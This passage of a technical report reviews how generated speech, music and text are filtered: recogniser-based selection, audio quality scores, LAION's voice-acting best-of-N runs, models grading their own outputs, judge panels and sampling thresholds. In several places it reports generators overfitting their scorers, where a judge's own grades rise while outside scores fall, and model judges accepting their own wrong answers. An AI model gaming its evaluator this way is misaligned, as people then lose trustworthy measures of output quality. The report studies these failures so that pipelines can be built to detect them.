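| Compressed Whisper, large | 26.0% | 18.2% | 27.1% |
| Compressed Whisper, small | 0.0% | 6.8% | 22.6% |

Under the Whisper test, the large compressed Whisper model recovered 3.3 times as much as wav2vec 2.0. Under the wav2vec 2.0 test, the selector from the wav2vec 2.0 family recovered 1.4 times as much as the large Whisper model. Belonging to the same family as the test model can't fully explain these results, because the small compressed Whisper model recovered nothing under the Whisper test. Yu and Kang also checked whether recognisers with similar internal representations gave similar rankings. They found no consistent pattern, but they compared only six pairs.

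These differences are small in absolute terms. The fall from F5-TTS's original 2.06 per cent to 1.88 per cent is about two words in every thousand. The paper also gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.030 in one place and below 0.001 in another, so the strength of the evidence is unclear.

To depend less on any one recogniser, the pipeline can use two recognisers from different families to rank all the candidates. Rank averaging then picks the recording with the best average rank, while max-rank compares each recording's worse rank and picks the recording for which it is best. For example, if recording A is ranked first and fourth and recording B is ranked third by both recognisers, rank averaging puts A ahead (2.5 against 3), but max-rank puts B ahead because its worse rank is third instead of fourth.

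With five recordings per sentence, both methods lowered the WER under all three tests. The average fell from 1.83 to 1.65 per cent with rank averaging and to 1.63 with max-rank. The large compressed Whisper model alone reached 1.68, and with ten recordings it tied with both methods at 1.61. Combining selectors seems most useful as protection against choosing a poor one, because with five recordings wav2vec 2.0 alone raised the WER under the Whisper test from 2.06 to 2.20 per cent.

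The experiment covered only one generator and English audiobook sentences, and no people listened to the recordings. Still, its main recommendation is to report the WER from at least two families of recogniser with separate training histories, which is easy to do. If the pipeline uses one of them to select recordings, the other gives a more independent result.

### Scores for voices, sound quality and music

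Selecting recordings for correct words does little for the voice. In Yu and Kang's experiment it left the automatic scores for speaker similarity and naturalness almost unchanged. A pipeline that cares about those qualities has to score them separately, and these are some common choices:

| Score | What its developers trained it on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | Recordings of many speakers, to tell them apart | Wrong words, unsuitable emotion |
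| UTMOS | Listeners' ratings of synthetic speech | Wrong words, a changed voice |
| DNSMOS | Listeners' ratings of speech after noise removal | Wrong words, a changed voice |
| CLAP | Audio clips paired with captions | Single requirements in a longer request |
| SongEval | Musicians' ratings of songs | Whether the song fits the request |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | People's ratings of speech, music and other sounds | Whether the audio fits the request |

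Speaker similarity and CLAP both convert their inputs into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculate how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = a·b / (|a||b|).

For speaker similarity, a and b represent the generated voice and a reference recording of the speaker. For CLAP, they represent the audio and a text description, so CLAP can score any kind of sound, such as rain on a tin roof or a string quartet, against a prompt. However, its single score doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the audio.

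Speaker similarity scores may not detect an unsuitable tone, because a network that recognises speakers has to ignore differences between one person's calm and angry speech. For example, it may give a high score to a cheerful reading of a funeral notice, as long as the voice is right.

UTMOS and DNSMOS predict a mean opinion score, the average rating that a group of listeners would give, usually from 1 to 5. Neither model receives the target text, so fluent nonsense can score well. *Confidence-Based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (Yamauchi, Murata and Seki, 2026) describes a model for cleaning up noisy speech that turned "I just love how you can play guitar" into "I just love now you can so didn't harm". UTMOS predicted a rating of 4.01 for the resulting recording, which put it in the top 39 per cent.

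### How well the scores agree with listeners

For music, *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with expert ratings. It split each request into requirements that a listener could check one at a time. A request for battle music in a video game, for example, produced requirements for flute parts, African drum rhythms and an open, spacious sound. Three music experts gave 1,536 ratings of how well 100 clips met individual requirements, without knowing which system had made each clip.

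The best automatic judge was Music Flamingo, a model that processes music and text. The researchers asked it whether the clip met the requirement and used the probability of "yes" as the score, as in the P(yes) method for text. The middle column of the table gives the rank correlation with the experts' ratings. The last column shows how often, across 147 pairs of clips for the same request, the method put the two clips in the same order as the experts.

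| Method | Correlation for single requirements | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Music Flamingo, probability of "yes" | 0.690 | 79.6% |
| Music Flamingo, written grade from 1 to 5 | 0.552 | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, probability of "yes" | 0.509 | 74.1% |
| Music Flamingo's description, graded by a text model | 0.436 | 57.8% |
| CLAP | 0.245 | 62.6% |

CLAP agreed only weakly with the experts, although it may do better with full captions than with such short requirements. Music Flamingo's written grades also did worse than its probabilities. The least reliable way to order clips was to have Music Flamingo describe each one and a text model grade the description, probably because the description left out details relevant to the requirement.

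Even the best method put about one pair in five in the wrong order. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among experts, but each rating came from a single expert, so the results don't show how often two experts would have agreed.

Liu and colleagues also used the judge inside a pipeline. On a set of 20 requests, plain best-of-nine selection raised the score of ACE-Step, an open music generator, from 75.9 to 80.0 out of 100. Their method, which revises the prompt based on the requirements earlier clips missed, reached 83.6 with the same number of clips. The score of YuE2-3B, another open generator, rose from 81.6 to 84.8 with best-of-nine selection and to 87.2 with prompt revision.

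Across all 100 requests, the method raised YuE2-3B's score to 82.1, just ahead of the commercial system Suno v5.5 at 81.9. However, Music Flamingo both selected the clips and produced these scores. It used one list of requirements for selection and another, revised by experts, for the final scores, which removes only part of the overlap. The method also improved each generator's results when two other models did the scoring.

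The researchers also ran a blind listening study, but it didn't include YuE2-3B. Experts rated ACE-Step's clips higher on average with the method than without it. They rated the clips made with the method below Suno v5.5's but preferred them to MiniMax music-3.0's, although Music Flamingo had scored MiniMax's slightly higher (77.0 to 76.3). The automatic judge therefore seems able to detect a large improvement, but less dependable for ranking systems with similar scores.

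Automatic scores for music can also favour different clips. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew six clips per prompt, ranked them by one score, and trained the generator MusicGen-small to prefer the highest-ranked clips. Training on the Audiobox-Aesthetics ranking raised that score by 0.58 but lowered the CLAP and SongEval scores. Training on the CLAP or SongEval ranking lowered the Audiobox-Aesthetics score. A filter that uses only one of these scores might therefore accept clips that are worse in other ways.

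All three scores rose, though by less, when models that process audio and text graded the clips on a seven-part rubric instead. But in a test with ACE-Step, Music Flamingo had to give all seven grades in one reply and gave every part the same grade on more than 98 per cent of clips. Training on those grades lowered all three outside scores, even though Music Flamingo's own grades for the new clips went up. Asking for each grade separately solved the problem in the main test, but in a longer run the outside scores later fell while Music Flamingo's grades kept rising. A later section covers audio search that overfits its scorer, and compares filtering with giving the generator a quality score as an input.

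Measuring a property directly with a program usually works better than having a judge grade it. Wang and colleagues trained ACE-Step to produce music in a requested key. With a key detector as the reward, the share of clips in the right key rose from about 4 per cent, the level expected by chance, to 13 per cent. With rubric grades from Qwen3-Omni as the reward, the share did not improve. The key detector also measured the final result, so some of its advantage could come from its own errors. The rubric grades achieved about a quarter of the gain from direct measurement for tempo, and about a sixth for instruments.

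A small test before training had already shown that Qwen3-Omni's grades didn't separate clips in the right key from the rest. The researchers took 150 clips with known properties and checked that the judge returned valid grades, that its grades differed between parts of the rubric, and that correct clips scored higher than incorrect ones. For instruments, they also swapped those requested in the prompt for different ones, which should lower the score. The same kind of test would suit any audio filter.

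Wang's team finished with a listening test of their best model. Seven people made 52 comparisons and preferred the trained model in 36 (69 per cent). The 95 per cent interval, 48 to 89 per cent, includes an even split. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.008, but that test treats all 52 judgements as independent when each listener made several. The result is encouraging, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

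### The generator's own confidence

A generator that produces audio tokens calculates a probability for each one, so the pipeline can score a recording by the generator's confidence, much like perplexity for text. Yamauchi and colleagues tried this with Genhancer, a model that generates clean speech from a noisy recording. Genhancer makes some mistakes similar to those of text-to-speech models, such as leaving out sounds or changing the voice. The codec uses several layers of tokens for each time step, and the score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the first layer, which has the greatest effect on what people hear.

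To test the score, the researchers added noise to about 100 hours of clean speech, so they could compare Genhancer's output with the clean originals. Confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with PESQ, a standard measure of how closely a speech signal matches a clean reference, compared with 0.61 for UTMOS. Its correlation with word accuracy was 0.73, slightly lower than the 0.77 for Whisper's confidence in its own transcript.

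The garbled sentence about the guitar shows how much the threshold matters. It ranked 81 per cent of the way down the list by confidence, so a filter that keeps the best 80 per cent of recordings would reject it, but one that keeps the best 90 per cent would accept it.

The researchers then used Genhancer to clean 280,130 recordings of real-world speech and trained a text-to-speech model on those with the highest confidence scores. Without filtering, the model's speech had a WER of 20.5 per cent. This fell to 18.1 per cent when they kept the top 70 per cent of recordings, but rose to 20.2 per cent when they kept only half, presumably because the model had too little speech left to learn from. The best UTMOS score came from keeping 80 per cent. All these measurements were automatic, so listeners might prefer a different threshold.

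Confidence did better here than perplexity did in the I-SHEEP experiments on text, possibly because speech enhancement has more or less one right answer, the clean version of the recording, whereas a writing prompt has many. Text-to-speech probably falls in between, because people can read the same sentence well in different ways. Filtering its output by confidence might therefore favour flat, predictable readings.

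The likelihood can also come from a separate model. *AMUSE* (Kim, Lee and Donahue, 2025) describes a songwriting assistant in which GPT-4o suggests chord progressions to match a picture or some text. GPT-4o's suggestions often didn't make musical sense, so a model trained only on human-composed progressions filters out the unrealistic ones. The filter works on chord symbols, not sound, and checks only whether the chords are plausible, so GPT-4o still has to make them fit the picture or text.

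### Selecting and reporting with the same score

LAION's *Voice-Acting Best-of-10* shows what can go wrong when one score both selects the outputs and measures the improvement. LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets and models, had a speech model imitate 20 human voice clips. The model performed a new emotional script ten times for each voice. Two automatic scores rated every take and the original human clip. One, called "blend", measured expressive quality from 0 to 10, and the other measured how genuine the voice sounded from 0 to 6. The formula for choosing a take was

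combined score = max(0, 1 − WER) × (genuineness + blend),

with both scores first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the WER term is sensible, because a convincing voice can't then make up for missing words.

The highest-scoring take beat the human clip in all 20 groups on both scores. But even without selection, the average take beat the average human clip, 1.48 to 1.09 on genuineness and 3.34 to 2.89 on blend. It seems unlikely that ordinary synthetic takes really sounded more genuine than people. The human clips may have been poor recordings, or the score may depend more on recording quality than on how human the speech sounds.

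For these comparisons, LAION chose the best take separately for each score and left out the WER term. In one group, the only take that beat the human clip on blend had a WER of 93 per cent, so it got almost none of the words right. With the combined formula, which a real pipeline would use, the selected take beat the human clip on genuineness in 95 per cent of groups and on blend in 85 per cent.

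LAION's *Voice-Acting Best-of-32* used 50 human clips and scripts in both English and German. The average take scored below the human clips, but the selected take still beat them 71 per cent of the time on genuineness and 73 per cent on blend. On blend, it won in 92 per cent of German groups but only 54 per cent of English ones, even though both used the same human clips. The speech model may perform better in German, or the score may favour German speech, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. One German take scored 6.65 out of 10 on blend despite a WER of 100 per cent, so the combined formula needs the WER term.

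The largest run, LAION's *Best-of-100 voice-acting selection across speaker identities*, measured how the advantage over the human clips grew with the number of takes. The advantage in genuineness was −0.05 points for a single take, +0.97 for the best of 10, +1.20 for the best of 32 and +1.40 for the best of 100. The page describes a design with 50 voices but lists only two groups, so it is unclear how many voices these averages cover.

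A rising curve like this would appear even if the score were random noise. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 32 is 2.07 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. The selected takes may well be better than the others, but the increase in their scores can't show how much better.

LAION mentions no human listeners in the best-of-100 run, and the gains reported for the two smaller runs were also measured with the same scores used to rank the takes. A fairer test would play listeners the selected take, a random take and the human clip in random order, without telling them which is which. If they liked the selected take no better than the random one, the selection would have improved only the score.

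## Whether a model can grade its own output

When a pipeline uses the generator as its own evaluator, bad outputs can pass for three reasons. The model may be too lenient with outputs from any generator. It may favor its own outputs, perhaps because of their style. Or it may repeat the mistake it made when generating. For example, a model that has learned the wrong opening year for a bridge will write that year and then confirm it. A stricter threshold may be enough to correct for leniency, but catching a repeated mistake requires information from outside the model.

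### Telling the reasons apart

To tell these faults apart, a designer needs both right and wrong answers from several generators. The table shows hypothetical acceptance rates for three judges, each with one fault.

| Judge | Own right answers | Others' right answers | Own wrong answers | Others' wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Prefers its own style | 95% | 80% | 45% | 30% |
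| Repeats its own errors | 90% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

If a designer tested the judges only on their own wrong answers, the result would be 70 per cent for both the lenient judge and the one that repeats its errors. To tell them apart, the designer would also need to test them on other models' wrong answers.

Many studies instead measure self-preference by how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. This raw win rate is misleading because the judge's answer may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as

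P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b),

where δ is the difference in quality, b is the judge's bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The win rate alone can't separate δ from b. The researchers therefore subtract the win rate that a set of "gold" judges gives the same answers. They call the result the DBG score, and a positive score indicates self-preference.

The win rate a model gives its own answers can be misleading about self-preference unless it is compared with the rate from gold judges. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 per cent against those of Llama-3.1-70B, but the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5 per cent, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Llama split the wins evenly, which favoured its own answers, since the gold judges gave it only 45.5 per cent.

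The gold judges were three other language models, and they agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs, so a DBG score of a few points is weak evidence of self-preference. A poor judge can also get a high score without any self-preference. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version, and Chen's team concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time, so if the gold judges picked that answer only 8 per cent of the time, its DBG score would be 42.

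Training a model to reason at length didn't reliably remove the bias. Among three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary version scored 2.6 points, and two reasoning versions scored 0.6 and 4.8.

### Accepting one's own errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how models judge their own wrong answers with how they judge those of other models. They tested six small open vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without seeing the reference answers. A text model decided which answers were right by comparing them with the references, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 examples.

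On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers. They also accepted about 81 per cent of their right ones, calculated from the paper's averages, so self-grading barely separated the two. In one sample, 41 per cent of the initial answers were right. At these acceptance rates, keeping only the accepted answers would raise that share to only about 45 per cent.

Much of this was leniency. In a separate test, the researchers gave Phi-4-Multimodal two different answers to the same question, one at a time. It accepted both in 187 of 255 cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

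To look for an effect beyond leniency, the researchers had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without telling them which model had written it. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical model allowed for some judges being more lenient than others and for some generators' errors being more convincing to everyone. It then estimated how much more likely each judge was to accept an error of its own:

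| Judge | Odds ratio for accepting its own errors |
|---|---:|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a judge is as likely to accept its own errors as other models' errors. For example, if a judge accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors, the odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise those odds to 3.48 for the judge's own errors, so it would accept 78 per cent of them. With a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93 per cent.

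These ratios don't show whether the models favour all their own answers or only their own errors. A further test used 1,200 answers, half of them right. The judges accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by an average of 17.6 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for right ones. The difference of 7.1 points has a 95 per cent interval of 2.2 to 12.0, so the preference seems stronger for errors. But the difference varied widely between models, from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4. When the researchers measured it as an odds ratio, it wasn't significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

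A judge that works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches will accept its own answers whether they are right or wrong. It will also reject another model's right answer whenever it gets the question wrong itself. This matching, rather than style, may well explain much of the result, because the prompt asked for concise answers, which leave little room for a recognisable style.

### How far the medical result applies to text and audio

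The 71 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to other tasks. When five of the models judged answers about both medical and general images, their false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower for the general images. Larger models may also do better. None of the questions involved long texts or recordings.

The problem probably does carry over to tasks where checking an output takes the same knowledge or perception as producing it, such as recalling a fact without a source. For audio, the closest match would be a model judging whether its own music contains the requested flute. If it can't tell a flute from a clarinet, it may generate the wrong sound and then approve it.

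The result is weaker evidence about checks that bring in new information, such as running code or comparing a transcript with a script. The evaluator's errors still matter in these checks, and the speech recognisers described earlier showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

### Why stronger generators' errors are harder to catch

A better generator makes fewer errors, but they are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, and judge one another's solutions. As the generators improved, the judges accepted slightly more of the right solutions but caught far fewer of the wrong ones.

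In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is the stronger generator, but it also belongs to the judge's family, so this example can't show how much of the drop comes from strength alone. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend, including those from other families.

Zhou's team found that weak generators often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The team had a language model count the surface errors, and it found fewer in solutions from stronger generators.

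A designer who upgrades the generator but keeps the same evaluator may therefore get less from the filter. Suppose that half of the old generator's answers are right, and that the filter accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 32 per cent of wrong ones. Filtering then raises the share of right answers from 50 to 74 per cent. If the new generator gets 80 per cent right, and the filter still accepts 90 per cent of right answers but now accepts 83 per cent of wrong ones, filtering raises the share only from 80 to 81 per cent, though this is still better than the old filtered output's 74 per cent.

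A weaker generator with a good filter can come close to a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether judges recognised right answers. Judges often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they were checking, so they rejected right answers when their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1 per cent of false rejections involved this mistake. Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, but extra ability helped little on hard problems.

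### Frontier models checking their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* uses proofs to test self-grading in stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025, wrote 200 solutions to olympiad problems, and experts marked 1,860 steps in them. Each model then judged the steps in its own solutions and in those of the other two.

Claude Sonnet 4 was lenient, marking most steps correct regardless of which model had written them. Gemini and GPT-5 both missed more errors in Gemini's proofs than in the other two models' proofs, so Gemini's errors may just have been harder to find. If Gemini had been the only judge, it would have seemed to be repeating its own mistakes.

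Both GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9 per cent of its own correct steps but 85.1 per cent of GPT-5's. This is an advantage in a pipeline because the filter discards fewer good outputs.

### Where self-preference comes from

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiar wording. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judges compared them. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Style seems to account for part of the effect, although rewriting may also have hidden real differences in quality.

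Training is another likely cause of self-preference, because it shapes both what a model writes and what it prefers. When Chen's team trained two different models on the same data, both showed less self-preference, perhaps because their answers became more alike and each judge had less of a distinct style to prefer. Shared training isn't an obvious remedy for a pipeline, since the models may also share more errors.

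The researchers also found that judge models put more weight, called attention, on the words in their own answers. It isn't clear whether this causes the preference or simply accompanies it.

Gaps in a model's knowledge explain repeated errors better than its style does. A model that hasn't learned what a finding looks like on a scan can make the same error when grading its output as when generating it, even if it doesn't recognise its own wording.

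### Fresh contexts, hidden authors and objective questions

A fresh context and hidden authorship are easy to try, but Jin's models still favoured their own errors under both conditions. A fresh context can remove the influence of earlier reasoning, as in Khullar's test with code, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge. Hiding the author's name leaves the author's style in place. Rewriting every candidate in a neutral style before judging it would hide more of that style, but it would require another model call. The pipeline should still return the original text, and the designer should check that the rewriting hasn't corrected any faults.

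Objective rubrics make grading depend less on taste, but a model may still be unable to answer an objective question correctly. Most of the medical questions had a definite right answer, such as the side of the body or the number of findings, and the models still accepted their own errors.

Splitting one verdict into smaller ones can help a capable judge but can make a weaker one less accurate. In *Hard2Verify*, some prompts asked directly for the first wrong step, while others asked for a verdict on every step. Judging every step raised balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right cases and on wrong cases, from 70.6 to 76.7 per cent for GPT-5 and from 52.5 to 66.1 for Gemini. Several weaker judges became worse at finding errors when they judged every step.

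### Solving the problem again

Another idea is to have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer. Jin and colleagues tried this on wrong answers, and in 79.0 per cent of cases the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A stricter rescoring lowered that figure to 75.7 per cent, with 8.3 per cent of the new answers right and the remaining 16.0 per cent containing a different or unresolved error.

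Agreement between the original answer and a new solution is weak evidence that either is right. Used in place of the ordinary check, it accepted 83 to 95 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Requiring agreement in addition to the ordinary check worked better, lowering the false acceptance rate on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, from 72.5 to 64.9 per cent.

### Asking a narrower question

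Jin and colleagues got a larger improvement from a method they call MirageCheck, which uses a disagreement between two answers to decide what to look for. Suppose the first answer places a shadow in the left lung. If the ordinary check accepts this answer, the method continues as follows:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says the right lung.
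2. In a step without the image, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side of the chest is the shadow?"
3. In a fresh context, the model answers this question from the image without seeing either of the earlier answers.
4. The model then reads the observation alongside both answers, in random order, and picks the one it supports. The first answer passes only if the model picks it.

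The second answer doesn't count as a vote. It only helps the model find a question whose answer could prove the first one wrong. The table compares the methods on PMC-VQA:

| Check | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary self-check | 85.2% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary check plus agreement with a new solution | 81.3% | 64.9% |
| MirageCheck | 68.6% | 40.3% |

MirageCheck rejects more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones, but the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers grows from 13 to 28 percentage points. If half the candidates were correct, precision would rise from 54 to 63 per cent. Rejecting more answers at random would instead narrow the gap, because it would lower both rates in proportion.

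The size of the overall improvement is less certain. The paper's results by dataset put MirageCheck's false acceptance rate 19.4 points below that of the best existing method, but its results by model put it 14.6 points below. These figures should match, since both should average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. MirageCheck also had slightly lower balanced accuracy than the best existing method on MedXpert-QA, a set of harder expert questions. It took about nine model calls per answer, which may be too many for a high-volume pipeline.

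A separate experiment supports asking a narrower question. Models had to judge whether a marked region was, for example, left or right of an image's centre. They were correct in 48 per cent of attempts without help, 57 per cent when told the region's horizontal position (the relevant fact), and 44 per cent when told its vertical position.

The same method could work for text. In the earlier kettle example, the pipeline could prompt a fresh model with "What capacity does the specification list?" without showing it the summary, and compare its answer with the summary. For speech, the pipeline could prompt a listening model to identify the platform number from the audio alone. Jin's results make these checks worth testing, but don't show how well they would work.

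### Using another model family

A different model doesn't share the generator's preference for its own answers, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that filtering helped most when the judge and generator came from different model families. But it can still be a worse judge. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 91.9 per cent of its own wrong answers, while Phi-4 accepted 46.4 per cent of its own. Dividing Huatuo's odds of accepting its own errors by its own-error ratio suggests that it would accept roughly 72 per cent of other models' errors. Having Huatuo check Phi-4's answers could therefore let through more errors than having Phi-4 check them itself.

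Models from different families can also make the same mistakes, so using judges from two companies doesn't guarantee independent evaluations. This matters even more when a pipeline uses a larger panel.

### Panels and effective votes

Running the same judge repeatedly gives little new information. In *Hard2Verify*, majority votes among up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B were barely more accurate than a single judgment. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score, the harmonic mean of the shares of right and wrong steps it identified, from 59.7 to 70.9. In a small test by Jin's team, a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76 per cent of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56 per cent.

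A panel of different models should do better if the models make different errors. To measure this, mark each judge's verdict on each test item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculate the correlation between every pair of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance by k, but correlated errors cancel less. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. Nine judges give nine effective votes if the correlation r is 0, and one if r is 1.

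*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. At this correlation, a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

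The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

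Using judges from different model families helped little. The average correlation between models from different families was 0.389, only 0.047 lower than within a family. Keeping just the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. More complicated voting rules closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that closed more on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

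Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. The study covers choices between fixed answers, and judges might disagree in more useful ways about a story or a song.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. Their main panel used five open models with two prompts each, and its ten judges gave 3.5 effective votes. The researchers also compared panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which one answer is known to be better:

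| Panel | Effective votes | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five open models | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but together they provided fewer effective votes than three Google models. They made few errors, but often the same ones. Adding the open models doubled the frontier panel's effective votes because the two groups made mostly different errors.

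The mixed panel still wasn't the most accurate on these pairs, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that it was. It was the most accurate on a second dataset about safety, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for GPT, Claude and Grok. Effective votes measure how much the judges duplicate one another, not how good they are, so a weak judge with unusual errors can raise the number and still make the verdict worse.

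Counting every vote as independent can also make an evaluation look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one kind of answer was significantly better. For one category of questions, they found a significant difference in 79 per cent of the sets when they treated each vote as a separate observation, but in only 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one. A designer who uses a panel to compare two filters should therefore treat each output, rather than each vote, as one observation.

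A panel of judges may still be worthwhile if it beats its best judge on labelled examples from the pipeline's own task. Otherwise, using that judge alone makes more sense.

### When self-grading is enough

Self-grading doesn't require a second model, and a written verdict takes only one more call. A pipeline that runs its own model can also use the model's token probabilities or internal activations, which Kumaran's team found more informative than a written verdict. A stronger outside evaluator isn't always worth paying for. Zhou and colleagues found that, with strong generators, GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, although neither helped much.

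Self-grading is most promising when checking an answer is easier than producing it and the model has everything it needs to do the check. For example, a model can check its own summary against a source document more reliably than it can check a fact from memory.

The decision should depend on how often the model accepts its own bad outputs. To reach a target precision P, the false acceptance rate F has to satisfy

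F ≤ pT(1 − P) / ((1 − p)P),

where p is the share of outputs that are acceptable and T is the true acceptance rate. Suppose that 60 per cent of outputs are acceptable and the filter accepts 80 per cent of those. A pipeline that publishes its outputs directly might need a precision of 95 per cent, so it could accept only about 6 per cent of the bad ones. If a person reviews the outputs and 80 per cent precision is enough, the limit is 30 per cent.

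It is reasonable to use self-grading if it stays below this limit on the generator's outputs that people judged bad, and if it doesn't keep missing the same serious fault. If it fails, a check that brings in new information is worth trying before adding more judges. Changing the generator requires a new test, because the old evaluator may not catch the new model's errors.

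## How many samples to draw and how strict to be

Once a designer has an evaluator, they still have to choose the threshold and the maximum number of candidates the pipeline may draw for each prompt. These settings depend on each other. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad outputs through but also rejects more good ones, so the pipeline needs more draws before one passes.

### The success formula

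Suppose the pipeline draws N candidates for a prompt and picks one at random from those that pass. As before, p is the share of acceptable candidates, and T and F are the true and false acceptance rates. A single candidate is acceptable and passes with probability a = pT, and it passes at all with probability s = a + (1 − p)F. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that the pipeline returns an acceptable output:

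success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the probability that at least one of the N candidates passes the filter, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the filter's precision. It doesn't depend on N, so drawing more samples can't raise the pipeline's success rate above a/s.

The proof puts the candidates in random order, so picking at random among the accepted ones is the same as picking the first accepted one. A pipeline that stops at its first accepted candidate therefore succeeds as often as one that draws all N and picks at random among those accepted, but it needs only (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s draws on average, where s is the probability that a candidate is accepted.

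The formula assumes that the candidates for a prompt are independent. If the generator keeps producing near-copies of the same text, extra draws help less than the formula predicts.

### A lenient and a strict filter

The table covers a prompt for which 60 per cent of candidates are acceptable. The lenient filter has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, and the strict one has T = 0.5 and F = 0.05. Each cell gives the chances of a good output, a bad output and no output.

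| Maximum draws | Lenient: good / bad / none | Strict: good / bad / none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 54% / 12% / 34% | 30% / 2% / 68% |
| 3 | 79% / 17% / 4% | 64% / 4% / 31% |
| 10 | 82% / 18% / 0% | 92% / 6% / 2% |

The lenient filter gives more good outputs for up to five draws, and the strict one gives more from six draws on. At most 82 per cent of outputs are good with the lenient filter, and at most 94 per cent with the strict one. The lenient filter almost reaches its limit after three draws, so a designer who wants better results has to raise the threshold.

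With a single draw, 60 per cent of outputs would be good without a filter, and any filter can only reduce the number of good ones. Iyengar found the same effect in stored attempts by a programming agent to fix 492 real software issues. With one attempt per issue, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. The planning method described below selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

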